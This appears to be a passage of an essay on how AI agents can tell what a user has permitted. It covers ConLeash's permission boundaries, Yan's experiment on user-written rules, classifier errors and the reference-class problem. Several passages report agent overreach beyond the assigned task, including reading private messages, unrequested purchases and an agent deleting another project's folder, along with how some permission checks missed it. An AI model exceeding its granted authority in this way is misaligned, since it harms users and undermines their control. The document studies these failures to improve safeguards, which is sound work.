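What someone has permitted depends on more than their words. *Conditional Consent* (Chadha 2021) gives an example in which Penelope tells Quintin that he may borrow her car and use a pen that she wrongly believes is hers. Her words cover both, but the pen belongs to Rex, and she has no power to let others use it. Likewise, an owner who permits "any software purchase" cannot permit the agent to pay from someone else's account.

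Chadha also distinguishes two kinds of condition. "You can buy refundable software" limits which acts the owner permits. "If the bank approves our loan, you can buy software" gives no permission until the bank approves. A program that stores only categories of act can record the first sentence but not the second.

### One request through ConLeash

The program that Li and colleagues built, ConLeash, asks the user to choose the scope of a permission when the agent first needs it. In one of their test cases, the agent asks to search the folder /project/sales/ to answer a product inquiry. ConLeash intercepts the request and describes it with four labels, which together form what Li and colleagues call a boundary:

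- the source of the data, here a folder inside the project
- the destination, here the agent's own working context
- the sensitivity of the data, here not sensitive
- the effects of the action, here reading only

ConLeash then compares the boundary with the permissions that the user has already granted. A grant covers a request only if it is at least as wide on all four labels:

request ≤ grant if and only if source ≤ source, destination ≤ destination, sensitivity ≤ sensitivity and effects ≤ effects

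A file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole disk. For effects, permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write. If several permissions and prohibitions cover a request, ConLeash looks only at the narrowest ones. It follows them if they agree, and otherwise it asks the user.

No earlier grant covers the first search, so the user sees a prompt with options of different widths. In a similar case involving one source file, the options run from that file to everything in its folder and then to everything in the larger folder above. The user chooses the sales folder, and the case continues as follows:

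| Request | Source | Destination | Sensitive | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the sales folder | project folder | agent's context | no | read | asks, and the user grants the folder |
| Another request within the grant | project folder | agent's context | no | read | runs without a prompt |
| Read a settings file that may hold passwords | project folder | agent's context | yes | read | asks again |
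| Email a private key to a competitor | local disk | internet | yes | write | blocks the email |

The third request only reads from the same project folder, but the data are sensitive, so the grant does not cover it. A search of the user's home directory, which "always allow" would let through, would also trigger a new prompt because the source is wider. Widening one label leaves the others unchanged, so a user who extends the grant to the whole disk has still permitted only reading.

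The last request fails because the user wrote at the start, "Never send secret data externally". A language model translates such prohibitions into formal rules, and a separate call to the model writes test cases to check the translation. No later grant can override these rules. ConLeash also keeps the sensitivity label attached as data move, so an agent cannot avoid the rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

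A similar prompt for the June purchase might offer the owner four choices:

- this payment only
- software under €500 from this supplier
- software under €500 from any supplier
- any payment under €500 to any supplier

All four options fit a yes to the €450 purchase, so a plain yes would not tell the agent which one she accepts. Her choice tells the agent this and gives some evidence about the wider options she passed over, though it isn't quite a refusal of them, since she may simply want the agent to ask again. Here the owner decides how wide the permission is, whereas the preference for the fewest rules gave no reason to stop widening it.

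But she can choose only from what the program offers. If the prompt describes payments by account number, she cannot select "listed suppliers" even if that is what she means. Some tools let users change the wording. Gradion AI's *Manage permissions* describes a coding agent that asks to run a command such as "git add src/main.py", which marks one file for saving. If the user wants a lasting rule, the tool suggests "git add *", which covers every file, and the user can edit this pattern before saving it. The width of the suggestion still matters because people in a hurry may accept it unchanged.

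*AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, starts from the user's own words. A user can type a request to grant calendar access for July, and a language model translates it into a formal permission that the user can check and change before it takes effect. This method uses the user's categories, but the user has to understand the translation well enough to correct it.

Users also need a way to revoke permissions, since consent lasts only until they withdraw it. Of the 21 proposed systems that *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. In June 2026 the review also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a session's existing access to a folder. Even when users can delete a permission, the access may remain. In *AC4A*, two permissions can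 overlap, so deleting one doesn't remove access that the other still covers.

### How well ConLeash's boundaries worked

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces, each a series of tool requests from one task, with 3,538 requests in all. Some traces stayed within the user's earlier permissions, some went beyond them and some broke a standing prohibition. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of requests and flagged every one that went beyond an earlier grant. It did slightly worse with prohibitions, partly because its formal language could not express some of them. To enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", for example, it would need data on which email addresses belong to the company.

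The correct answers for these traces came from simulating ConLeash's own procedure with its four labels. A high score therefore shows that the program applies its categories consistently, but not that users would draw the same boundaries between them.

The team also collected 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies and replayed them through different permission systems. By the team's definition of a boundary, 291 of the 1,435 requests went beyond what the user had already permitted.

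| Permission system | Crossings caught, of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 |
| ConLeash | 278 |

"Always allow" caught none because it checks only which tool or server the agent is using. Auto mode's figure is low because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, its automated reviewer looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and does not track what the user has permitted. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary operation on local files, while ConLeash would have asked the user. The comparison favours ConLeash because the team used ConLeash's definition of a crossing to decide what counted. It also measured only the crossings each system caught, so a system could have scored well by asking too often.

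The best evidence on whether people can use such options comes from a study with 16 participants. Each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons for allowing a tool once or always. Participants created a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's requests needed no prompt because an earlier choice covered them. Participants were more confident that later actions would stay within what they had intended; their median rating was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the buttons. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

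Participants seem to have been willing to make lasting decisions once those decisions had limits. But this was a one-hour session with a researcher watching by video call, and the comparison tasks replayed recorded requests. Participants may have been polite about the new system, and nobody tested whether their chosen limits still suited them weeks later.

Each participant also wrote three prohibitions in ordinary language, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The three failures came from two participants whose instructions Li and colleagues judged too vague for the program, such as "don't touch my photos". The person who wrote that probably found it clear, but enforcing it requires specifying which files are photos and whether making a backup counts as touching them.

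### When people write the rules themselves

A larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan reports on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. In August 2026, each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

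The participants used one of three permission systems:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began.

The rule-writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

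People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the reviewer. After adjustment, the gap between the first two groups was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule-writing and reviewer groups was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it did not reliably save time, because setting up the rules also took time.

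Most of the rules did not decide anything in advance. Of the 140 that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The rule-writers faced 245 cases of overreach in total, seven for each of 35 people:

| Rule that applied | Cases | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the participant approved | 66, after the participant refused |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
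| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

So 133 of the 148 cases that went ahead did so because a person had just approved them. When the assistant asked, rule-writers were also more likely to say yes than the other participants, for every one of the seven actions:

| Action beyond the task | Approved when deciding on everything | Approved with automated reviewer | Approved under an "ask" rule |
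|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference is because people who chose "never" for private information were not asked about their messages. They would probably have refused, so their absence raises the approval rate among those who did answer. This doesn't explain the whole difference. If the "never" rules count as refusals, the assistant still read private messages for 19 of the 35 rule-writers (54%), compared with 35% of people who decided on everything.

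Yan did not collect the rule-writers' reasons, so the data do not show why they approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess. The three systems also differed in several ways, including how many prompts people saw, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules.

Several other features limit the result. The day was scripted, nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the session took about eleven minutes on average. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, but later recruited more participants only for the rule-writing group. The result does not depend on those later recruits. Among the 94 first-stage participants, rule-writers blocked 25 points less overreach than people who decided on everything, although only 16 of the 94 were rule-writers.

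"Overreach" here also means going beyond the assigned task, which can differ from going against the user's wishes. A participant who approved the lounge pass may have wanted one. If so, the approval really did permit an extra purchase, and counting it as a failure of protection is too harsh. Some approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but later had an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those the participant approved the action.

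Those earlier questions also suggest why so few people made firm rules. Each category had two examples. In 66 of the 140 pairs, the rule-writers answered the two differently, and 53 of those 66 led to an "ask" rule. Three of the four categories paired something the user had requested, such as paying a necessary fee, with something the assistant had come up with, such as buying an optional extra. A person who would allow the first and forbid the second cannot express that with one rule about spending money.

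"Spend money" is an ordinary category, but for many participants it was not projectible. Their answer about one case of spending did not carry over to another, because they often cared about whether they had requested the purchase. An owner who sorts payments by supplier would have the same trouble with a form with questions only about amounts.

Coarse categories are only part of the explanation. Everything in the private-information category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without hindering the task. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They did not know what the assistant would try, so it was reasonable to put off the decision. But an "ask" rule names a category without settling what the agent may do in it, so its protection depends on the answer to each later prompt.

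Yan proposes that a system could detect repeated answers and suggest a narrower rule for the user to confirm, for example that the agent may message a particular person. The options in ConLeash are similar in that users choose a scope when they face an actual request. That may be why Li and colleagues saw more lasting permissions than Yan saw firm rules, although Li's study had fewer participants, most of whom used AI agents at least weekly.

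### Deciding whether an act counts as spending money

Even a firm rule has to be applied to particular acts. If the owner tells the agent never to spend money without asking, someone must still decide whether it counts as spending money to start a free trial that becomes a paid subscription after a month. A working system has to assign actions to categories itself, but in Yan's experiment a researcher had done this beforehand, so misclassification could not affect the results.

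Yan used a language model to classify tools from their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, including some chosen because they were ambiguous or risky. Yan used 20 of these to improve the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It matched people's main label for 90% of them, but their complete set of labels for only 69%.

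Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model reported low confidence cut the misses to 11% and raised the false alarms to 7%. This helped only a little because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for asking on just three of the 120 tools.

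The labels could also change from one run to the next. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear ones received the same labels every time. ConLeash compares boundaries exactly, but the language model that assigns its labels also sometimes labelled a later request more strictly than an earlier one with the same tool, so the user saw an unnecessary prompt.

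Another limit of Yan's classifier is that it labels tools rather than individual requests. A tool that can both look up a subscription and renew it gets the same labels whichever the agent is doing. ConLeash avoids this by examining the details of each request, but its model needs several seconds to do so.

Goodman's problem reappears here in principle, because past uses of "spending money" fit countless ways of extending the phrase to new acts. But these classification errors are a smaller problem. The three people who labelled Yan's tools agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for types of action, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had a shared meaning to apply, and Yan could count the model's mistakes against it. Nobody can check the grue hypothesis this way before the switching date.

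The difficult cases are also difficult for ordinary reasons. The free trial is unclear because it costs nothing today but may cost something later, and the owner can say in a few words whether it counts. An agent can ask her about such an act if it recognises that the act is borderline. Most of the classifier's misses were dangerous because it made them confidently, so nothing prompted it to ask.

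A rule can be too broad even if the agent classifies every purchase correctly. An owner who permits "software under €500" may not have thought about a €450 licence that renews every month and costs €5,400 a year. The charge fits her words, but on Dougherty's account, whether she has permitted it depends on the evidence about what she intended, including what the agent would learn if it made the enquiries it should. With that much money involved, the agent should probably ask her.

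Dougherty holds that consent matters because the person who receives it can appeal to it when justifying an act to the person who gave it. An agent that bought an ordinary €450 program could point to the owner's statement, even if she later wished she had set a lower limit, whereas an agent that had inferred "any payment is permitted" from twelve approvals could point only to its own inference.

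## Choosing a reference class for the new act

An agent that cannot tell which rule the owner follows can still estimate how likely she is to approve the June purchase by counting how many earlier requests of the same sort she approved. Philosophers call the group of similar requests a reference class. Every act belongs to many reference classes, and the approval rate may differ between them. The reference-class problem is to decide which class's rate applies to the new act.

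The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures could be true. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, and his doctor cannot tell from these figures whether to send him. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

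The owner approved all twelve payments, so every class containing any of them had an approval rate of 100%, and this problem could not arise. Once the record contains refusals, approval rates can differ between classes.

### Sixty requests and six refusals

Suppose, then, that the firm's files go back further and contain another 48 requests from the previous year. With the twelve from this year, the record has sixty requests over seventeen months, all for less than €500. The owner approved 54 and refused six. Assume that she read each one carefully, and leave refund terms aside. Three features then sort the requests into eight kinds:

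| Purchase | Supplier | Amount | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| software | listed | under €400 | 25 | 0 |
| software | listed | €400 to €500 | 3 | 1 |
| software | unlisted | under €400 | 1 | 0 |
| software | unlisted | €400 to €500 | 0 | 0 |
| goods | listed | under €400 | 22 | 0 |
| goods | listed | €400 to €500 | 1 | 2 |
| goods | unlisted | under €400 | 2 | 2 |
| goods | unlisted | €400 to €500 | 0 | 1 |

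The June purchase is €450 software from an unlisted supplier, which is the one kind with no cases. It also belongs to several wider classes that do have cases:

| Class | Approved | Rate | Laplace-corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 54 of 60 | 90% | 0.89 |
| Software | 29 of 30 | 97% | 0.94 |
| Unlisted suppliers | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0.50 |
| €400 to €500 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Software from unlisted suppliers | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.67 |

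The last column uses a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

corrected rate = (approvals + 1) / (requests + 2)

This is the chance that the next answer is yes if the agent thought every approval rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before seeing any answers. Calculating it means adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to each class. This keeps a single approval from counting as certainty and changes the estimate for a class of sixty very little.

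The correction deals with small numbers, but the agent still has to choose between 0.94 for software and 0.50 for unlisted suppliers. The correction can also hide how much evidence there is. It gives 1/2 both for the kind with no cases and for unlisted suppliers, where the owner made six decisions and approved half.

Using all sixty requests avoids the choice, but that class is as over-broad as the any-payment rule. It includes every request, so a €5,000 order from an unknown supplier would also get a 90% chance.

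### Why a different theory of probability does not help

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the reference class problem arises even if we don't treat probabilities as frequencies. The paper takes the main interpretations of probability in turn.

- Frequentists identify a probability with how often something happens in a class, so they have to name the class.
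- The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The earlier calculation that gave every surviving rule equal weight, and so put the chance of approval at one half, was of this type.
- On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. Its value depends on which evidence goes in and on the language that describes it.
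- A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result. "The owner judging a software request" and "the owner judging a request about a stranger" are different set-ups, and one email can be both.
- Subjectivists treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. If they ask only that the beliefs be consistent with each other, they need no reference class, but then they also permit the agent to believe almost anything about the June purchase. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they need a class again.

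Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A request has one chance of approval given that it is for software and another given that its supplier is unlisted, but it has no unconditional chance of approval. This removes the puzzle of which probability is the true one. Hájek accepted that the agent still faces the practical question of which conditional probability should guide it.

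### The narrowest class with enough cases

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This is the most common answer, and a good one for many purposes. An insurer with data on millions of drivers can use age, region and type of car together and still have thousands of cases.

With sixty requests, the result depends on how many cases the agent considers reliable. Call one class narrower than another if it lies wholly inside it. The table shows which classes are narrowest once the agent has set a minimum size:

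| Minimum number of cases | Narrowest classes that contain the June purchase | Approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | software from unlisted suppliers; software at €400 to €500; unlisted suppliers at €400 to €500 | 100%, 75%, 0% |
| 2 to 4 | software at €400 to €500; unlisted suppliers | 75%, 50% |
| 5 or 6 | unlisted suppliers; €400 to €500; software | 50%, 50%, 97% |
| 7 or 8 | €400 to €500; software | 50%, 97% |
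| 9 to 30 | software | 97% |
| 31 to 60 | all requests | 90% |

Reichenbach's rule gives a single answer only if the agent requires at least nine cases in a class, and that answer is favourable. This requirement excludes the evidence against the purchase, even though demanding better statistics sounds cautious. The owner's doubts concern unlisted suppliers and larger sums, and those classes are the smallest because the agent has seldom asked about either. Halving the uncertainty in the approval rate for unlisted suppliers would take 24 requests instead of six, since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. At the present pace, the other 18 requests would take a little over four years to arrive.

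In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin proposed an amendment that narrows a class only by relevant features, meaning those that make a difference to the outcome on average. On his account, the right class is the one that shares every relevant feature with the new case. Details such as the weekday on which the agent sent the request therefore don't narrow the class, unless they affect how likely the owner is to approve.

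All three features in the owner's record seem relevant. She approved 97% of software requests and 83% of requests for goods, 94% of payments to listed suppliers and 50% of those to unlisted ones, and 96% of payments under €400 and 50% of larger ones. Franklin's method therefore picks out the class defined by all three features, which contains no past cases. The evidence that the difference between software and goods matters is the weakest, since a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if she treated them alike. But dropping that feature leaves the class of payments of €400 to €500 to unlisted suppliers, which contains only one case, and she refused it.

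Franklin also considers this situation, using a 1957 example from the philosopher Stephen Barker. Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. We know that 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, but we know nothing about Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of combining the two figures unsolved. If the rates for the wider classes are close, it hardly matters which one we use. If they are far apart, he thinks any combination of them is unreliable, and people may have to argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher has more to do with wealth.

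Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, is more hopeful about a related case, in which someone has a precise rate for a broad class but not for a narrower one inside it. He argues that one can often estimate the narrower class's rate from the broader one's and then use that estimate. For the June purchase, that inference could start from software or from unlisted suppliers, and because their rates differ, the two starting points would give different estimates for the empty class.

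Reichenbach took a stricter view of cases where nobody has data on the overlap of two classes. He thought no formal method could settle them and the only course was to collect that data. Here that means asking the owner about this purchase.

### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg spent several decades on rules for classes that disagree. He replaced each single rate with a range, which is wide when the class has few cases. Roughly, in the version that he and Choh Man Teng gave in *Uncertain Inference* (2001), the rules are:

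1. Two ranges conflict if neither lies inside the other.
2. If two classes conflict and one is part of the other, discard the broader class.
3. If the ranges that are left do not conflict, use the narrowest.
4. If they do conflict, use the range that covers them all.

(There is also a rule for data that come from several stages of sampling, which has no use here.)

Take the four classes with at least six cases and give each a standard 95% confidence interval:

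| Class | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 90% | 80% to 96% |
| Software | 97% | 83% to almost 100% |
| Unlisted suppliers | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| €400 to €500 | 50% | 16% to 84% |

The range for all requests conflicts with the range for unlisted suppliers. Requests for unlisted suppliers are a subset of all requests, so we drop the broader class. The ranges for unlisted suppliers and for €400 to €500 do not conflict, because one lies inside the other. The range for software conflicts with both, but the software class neither contains the other two classes nor falls within them, so the second rule cannot remove any more classes. The chance of approval is then between 12% and almost 100%. Including the classes with one or four cases would widen this range further.

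An agent can do little with such an answer, though the evidence may not justify a more precise one. Giving a range also distinguishes two situations to which Laplace's formula assigns the same probability, 50%. A class with no cases has a range from 0% to 100%, while six decisions that split evenly make the extremes unlikely. Kyburg's rules work best when one class lies inside another and has plenty of data, but in Venn's example and the owner's record, the classes only overlap.

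### Charles Shonubi's other trips

In the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen living in New Jersey, American courts had to choose a reference class for acts that nobody had observed. Customs officers detained him at Kennedy Airport in New York on 10 December 1991, and he passed 103 balloons he had swallowed, which held 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips to Nigeria in fifteen months. After a jury convicted him, his punishment under the federal sentencing guidelines depended on the total amount of heroin he had brought in across all his trips.

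The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight trips to get 3,419.2 grams and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The appeal court rejected this calculation in *United States of America v. Charles O. Shonubi* (Cardamone, 1993). It accepted that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on all eight trips but found no proof that he had carried the same amount each time.

On the second attempt, the prosecution used other smugglers as the reference class. David Boyum, its statistical expert, took the records of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period after swallowing heroin. They had carried an average of 432.1 grams. Boyum had a computer pick seven of their loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. From the results he calculated a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven earlier trips. Judge Weinstein found that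 the total for all eight was between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, and imposed the same sentence.

In an article called "Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?", Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked why those 117 people were the right group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports, they pointed out that Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, which was his day job. Toll collectors presumably bring in very little heroin. (Tillers (2004), in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?*, adds a correction to the title: the statistics bore on Shonubi's punishment, and the jury had already found him guilty without them.)

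Franklin's test rules out toll collectors as a reference class, since there is no reason to think that the job affects how much heroin a smuggler swallows. Michael Finkelstein, the defence's expert, raised a challenge at the hearing that was much harder to answer. He suggested that smugglers carry more as they gain experience, and that officers are more likely to catch the ones with large loads. The 117 would then be mostly experienced smugglers, and their average would overstate what Shonubi carried on his early trips. Weinstein replied that beginners practise by swallowing grapes. The files did not record how many trips each of the 117 had made, so nobody could check whether loads grew with experience. "Smugglers on their first trip" is an ordinary class, and the dispute over it was about how smugglers behave.

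The owner's record may have a similar bias, since the agent chose which purchases to send her. If the agent asked about unlisted suppliers only when it was already in doubt, the 50% rate comes from unusually doubtful purchases, and she might approve an ordinary purchase from a new supplier more often than that.

The appeal court rejected the second calculation as well. In *United States v. O Shonubi*, Newman (1997) objected that the law required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had carried, such as his own drug records or admissions. The figures for the 117 others "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but they were not evidence of that kind. The court wanted a strict standard because the guidelines punished conduct outside the conviction as severely as if a jury had convicted him of it. It ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams alone, and Weinstein reduced the sentence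 accordingly, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

So the court never decided which class was best. It refused to let statistics about other people settle the matter, and *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) describes that refusal as a political and moral choice that science cannot make. Agency law similarly requires an agent's belief about its authority to rest on something the principal has communicated. Approval rates from other firms would be like the records of the 117. The owner's own sixty answers are better evidence because they are about her, but all the competing classes come from those same answers.

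Another estimate in the case worked. A chemist weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Shonubi did not contest this on appeal, and Newman noted its assumption that all the balloons held heroin from one batch. A few cases can be enough if the class is that uniform. The six requests about unlisted suppliers are not that uniform, because five were for goods and one was for software, and the owner may think about the two quite differently.

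Statisticians who re-analysed the data after the trial found that a few unusually large loads among the 117 strongly affected the result, so an estimate above 3,000 grams was unstable. But even on the reading of the data most favourable to Shonubi, the total was above 1,000 grams, one of the thresholds in the guidelines, so the choice of model did not matter for that threshold. The owner's record does not give a similarly stable answer for the June purchase, because the rates run from 0% to 100%.

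Colyvan and Regan later described the reference-class problem as uncertainty about which statistical model to use. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, extend the idea to legal cases that rest almost entirely on one model. In a standard example, a bus hits a woman, and the only evidence is that the blue company runs 60% of the buses on the street. Steele and Colyvan suspect that people hesitate to hold the company liable partly because somebody could easily check the timetable. An agent choosing between a 50% rate and a 97% rate has the same reason to hesitate, because it can message the owner and ask.

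### Scoring the classes

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argued that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. Cheng compared an over-broad class to a straight line fitted to scattered points, which may miss the pattern, and an over-narrow class to a very flexible curve, which follows every random variation in the data and predicts badly. Cheng proposed that courts choose reference classes using the formulas statisticians use to balance a model's fit against its complexity.

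The best known is the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of rates that the model estimates and *L* is the chance it gives to the answers that the owner actually gave. A lower score is better. Each way of sorting the sixty requests is a model with one approval rate for each group:

| Requests sorted by | Rates estimated | AIC | Forecast for the June purchase |
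|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 41.0 | 90% |
| software or goods | 2 | 39.8 | 97% |
| software or goods, and supplier | 4 | 37.4 | 100% |
| supplier | 2 | 35.5 | 50% |
| amount | 2 | 32.0 | 50% |
| software or goods, and amount | 4 | 31.1 | 75% |
| all three | 7 | 27.9 | none |
| supplier and amount | 4 | 24.3 | 0% |

If a buyer in the firm wants the software and cites the 97% rate, and an accountant objects and cites the 50% rate for unlisted suppliers, the accountant wins with the lower score, 35.5 to 39.8. Cheng meant the method to be used for comparisons like this. He grants that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court only has to decide which of two parties' proposals is better.

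An agent working alone has no opposing party, so it has to propose all the classes itself. If it tries every combination of the three features, the lowest score goes to sorting by supplier and amount, and the forecast is then 0%. That forecast comes from one refused request, which was for goods. The model earns its score mainly from the 47 small payments to listed suppliers, every one of which the owner approved, and from separating them from the rest. A good score for the whole record does not mean that the model's rate for each group is trustworthy. (The theory behind AIC also assumes much larger samples than this.)

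Franklin thinks Cheng's approach is workable but doubts that models predict well because they have few parameters. Someone could build a family of curves from the wavy outline of a sheet of corrugated iron instead of a straight line, and the simplest member of that family would be wavy. He prefers methods that average over neighbouring cases and then test how well the result would have predicted each case if it had been missing from the data. Applying these methods to the June purchase requires judging which past requests are its neighbours. Some models also use cases from larger groups to help estimate the rate for a small one, instead of estimating every group's rate separately.

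### Gerrymandered classes and ordinary ones

These methods don't require an agent to sort requests by supplier, amount or type of purchase. An agent could put the June purchase in class R with the six requests that the owner refused, where the past approval rate is 0%, or in class A with the 54 that she approved, where it is 100%. Grouping it with three approved requests and one refused request gives 75%. There are 2<sup>60</sup> ways to choose which past requests to group with it, more than a quintillion, and together they produce every approval rate possible with 54 approvals and six refusals.

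AIC cannot exclude these classes. A model that sorts requests into R and everything else fits all sixty answers perfectly with only two rates, so it scores 4, far better than any model in the table. A model that sorts them into A and everything else also scores 4. The two models divide the past requests in the same way and differ only in where they place the June purchase, so one forecasts 0% and the other 100%.

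This is Goodman's problem in its original form. Past cases cannot separate the two models, "belongs to R" and "belongs to A", just as they cannot separate "grue" from "green". Unlike with emeralds, neither description here is the natural one. Goodman's entrenchment test would exclude both, since nobody sorts purchases either way.

Excluding them still leaves software at 97% and unlisted suppliers at 50%. Both are ordinary purchasing categories with a long history, and a complete solution to the grue problem would allow both. Cheng noticed the same problem with juries. Lawyers never propose a cancer risk calculated for women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan, because they know no jury would accept it. They propose plausible classes that conflict, and the jury's sense of what is natural gives little help in choosing between them.

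The two problems also differ in what they leave unknown. The green and grue hypotheses about emeralds conflict, and a reasoner who knew the colour of every emerald could tell which is false. But "the owner approves 97% of software requests" and "the owner approves half of the requests about unlisted suppliers" can both be true. Even if the agent had solved the inductive problem for both classes, and knew that both rates would hold for as long as the firm exists, it still would not know how the owner treats software from unlisted suppliers. That overlap is so small that it could have almost any approval rate without changing the other two.

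A solution to the reference-class problem would not solve the grue problem either. Franklin's method is to look for features that correlate with approval in the record, and no feature correlates with refusal more closely than membership of R. The method works only if someone has first listed the sensible features, and Franklin says that knowing which features are sensible comes partly from common sense or science. An agent therefore has to exclude gerrymandered classes before it compares rates, and then choose among ordinary classes by some other means.

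A cautious agent could use the lowest approval rate that any ordinary class gives. Some people have suggested a similar rule for DNA evidence, where a court would give the accused the benefit of the doubt by using the population that makes a chance match most likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this can weaken good evidence far more than necessary. In the owner's record, the lowest rate for the June purchase is 0%, which comes from a single refused order of goods. By combining enough features, the agent could find a small class that happens to have a low rate for almost any request, and it would end up asking about purchases that the owner has approved dozens of times.

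## Learning from past decisions which distinctions matter

The approval rates for software and for unlisted suppliers give different forecasts for the June purchase, and the agent does not know which grouping the owner uses. Her earlier answers may provide some evidence. If she has always treated payments to the same supplier alike, she probably cares who the supplier is, but if her answers about one supplier vary from payment to payment, she probably cares more about something else.

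### Bags of marbles

Goodman described this kind of evidence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds either only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but here it is reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in that bag are black. A more general hypothesis supports this conclusion, namely that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this an overhypothesis.

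His definition uses parent predicates. One predicate is a parent of another if it applies to the class of things the other picks out, taken as a whole. "Bagful from this stack" is a parent of "marble in the new bag", because the marbles in the new bag together make up a bagful. "Uniform in colour" is a parent of "black", because the class of black things is uniform in colour. A hypothesis is an overhypothesis of another if each of its two terms is a parent of the corresponding term in the other. In Goodman's theory, entrenchment first removes hypotheses like the one about grue, and overhypotheses then strengthen or weaken those that remain.

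For permissions, a bag is a category of payments and a marble is one of the owner's answers. Take the six requests about unlisted suppliers in the firm's files, of which she approved three and refused three. Suppose that they concerned only two suppliers, with three requests each. Her answers could have fallen in either of these ways:

| Record | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no |
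| Mixed | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no |

The approval rate for unlisted suppliers is 50% in both records, so an agent that uses unlisted suppliers as its reference class cannot tell the records apart. But an owner with the uniform record seems to decide whether she trusts a supplier and answer accordingly, while an owner with the mixed record seems to judge each payment separately. If the owner approves one payment to a new supplier, the agent has much more reason to expect a second approval if her record is uniform than if it is mixed.

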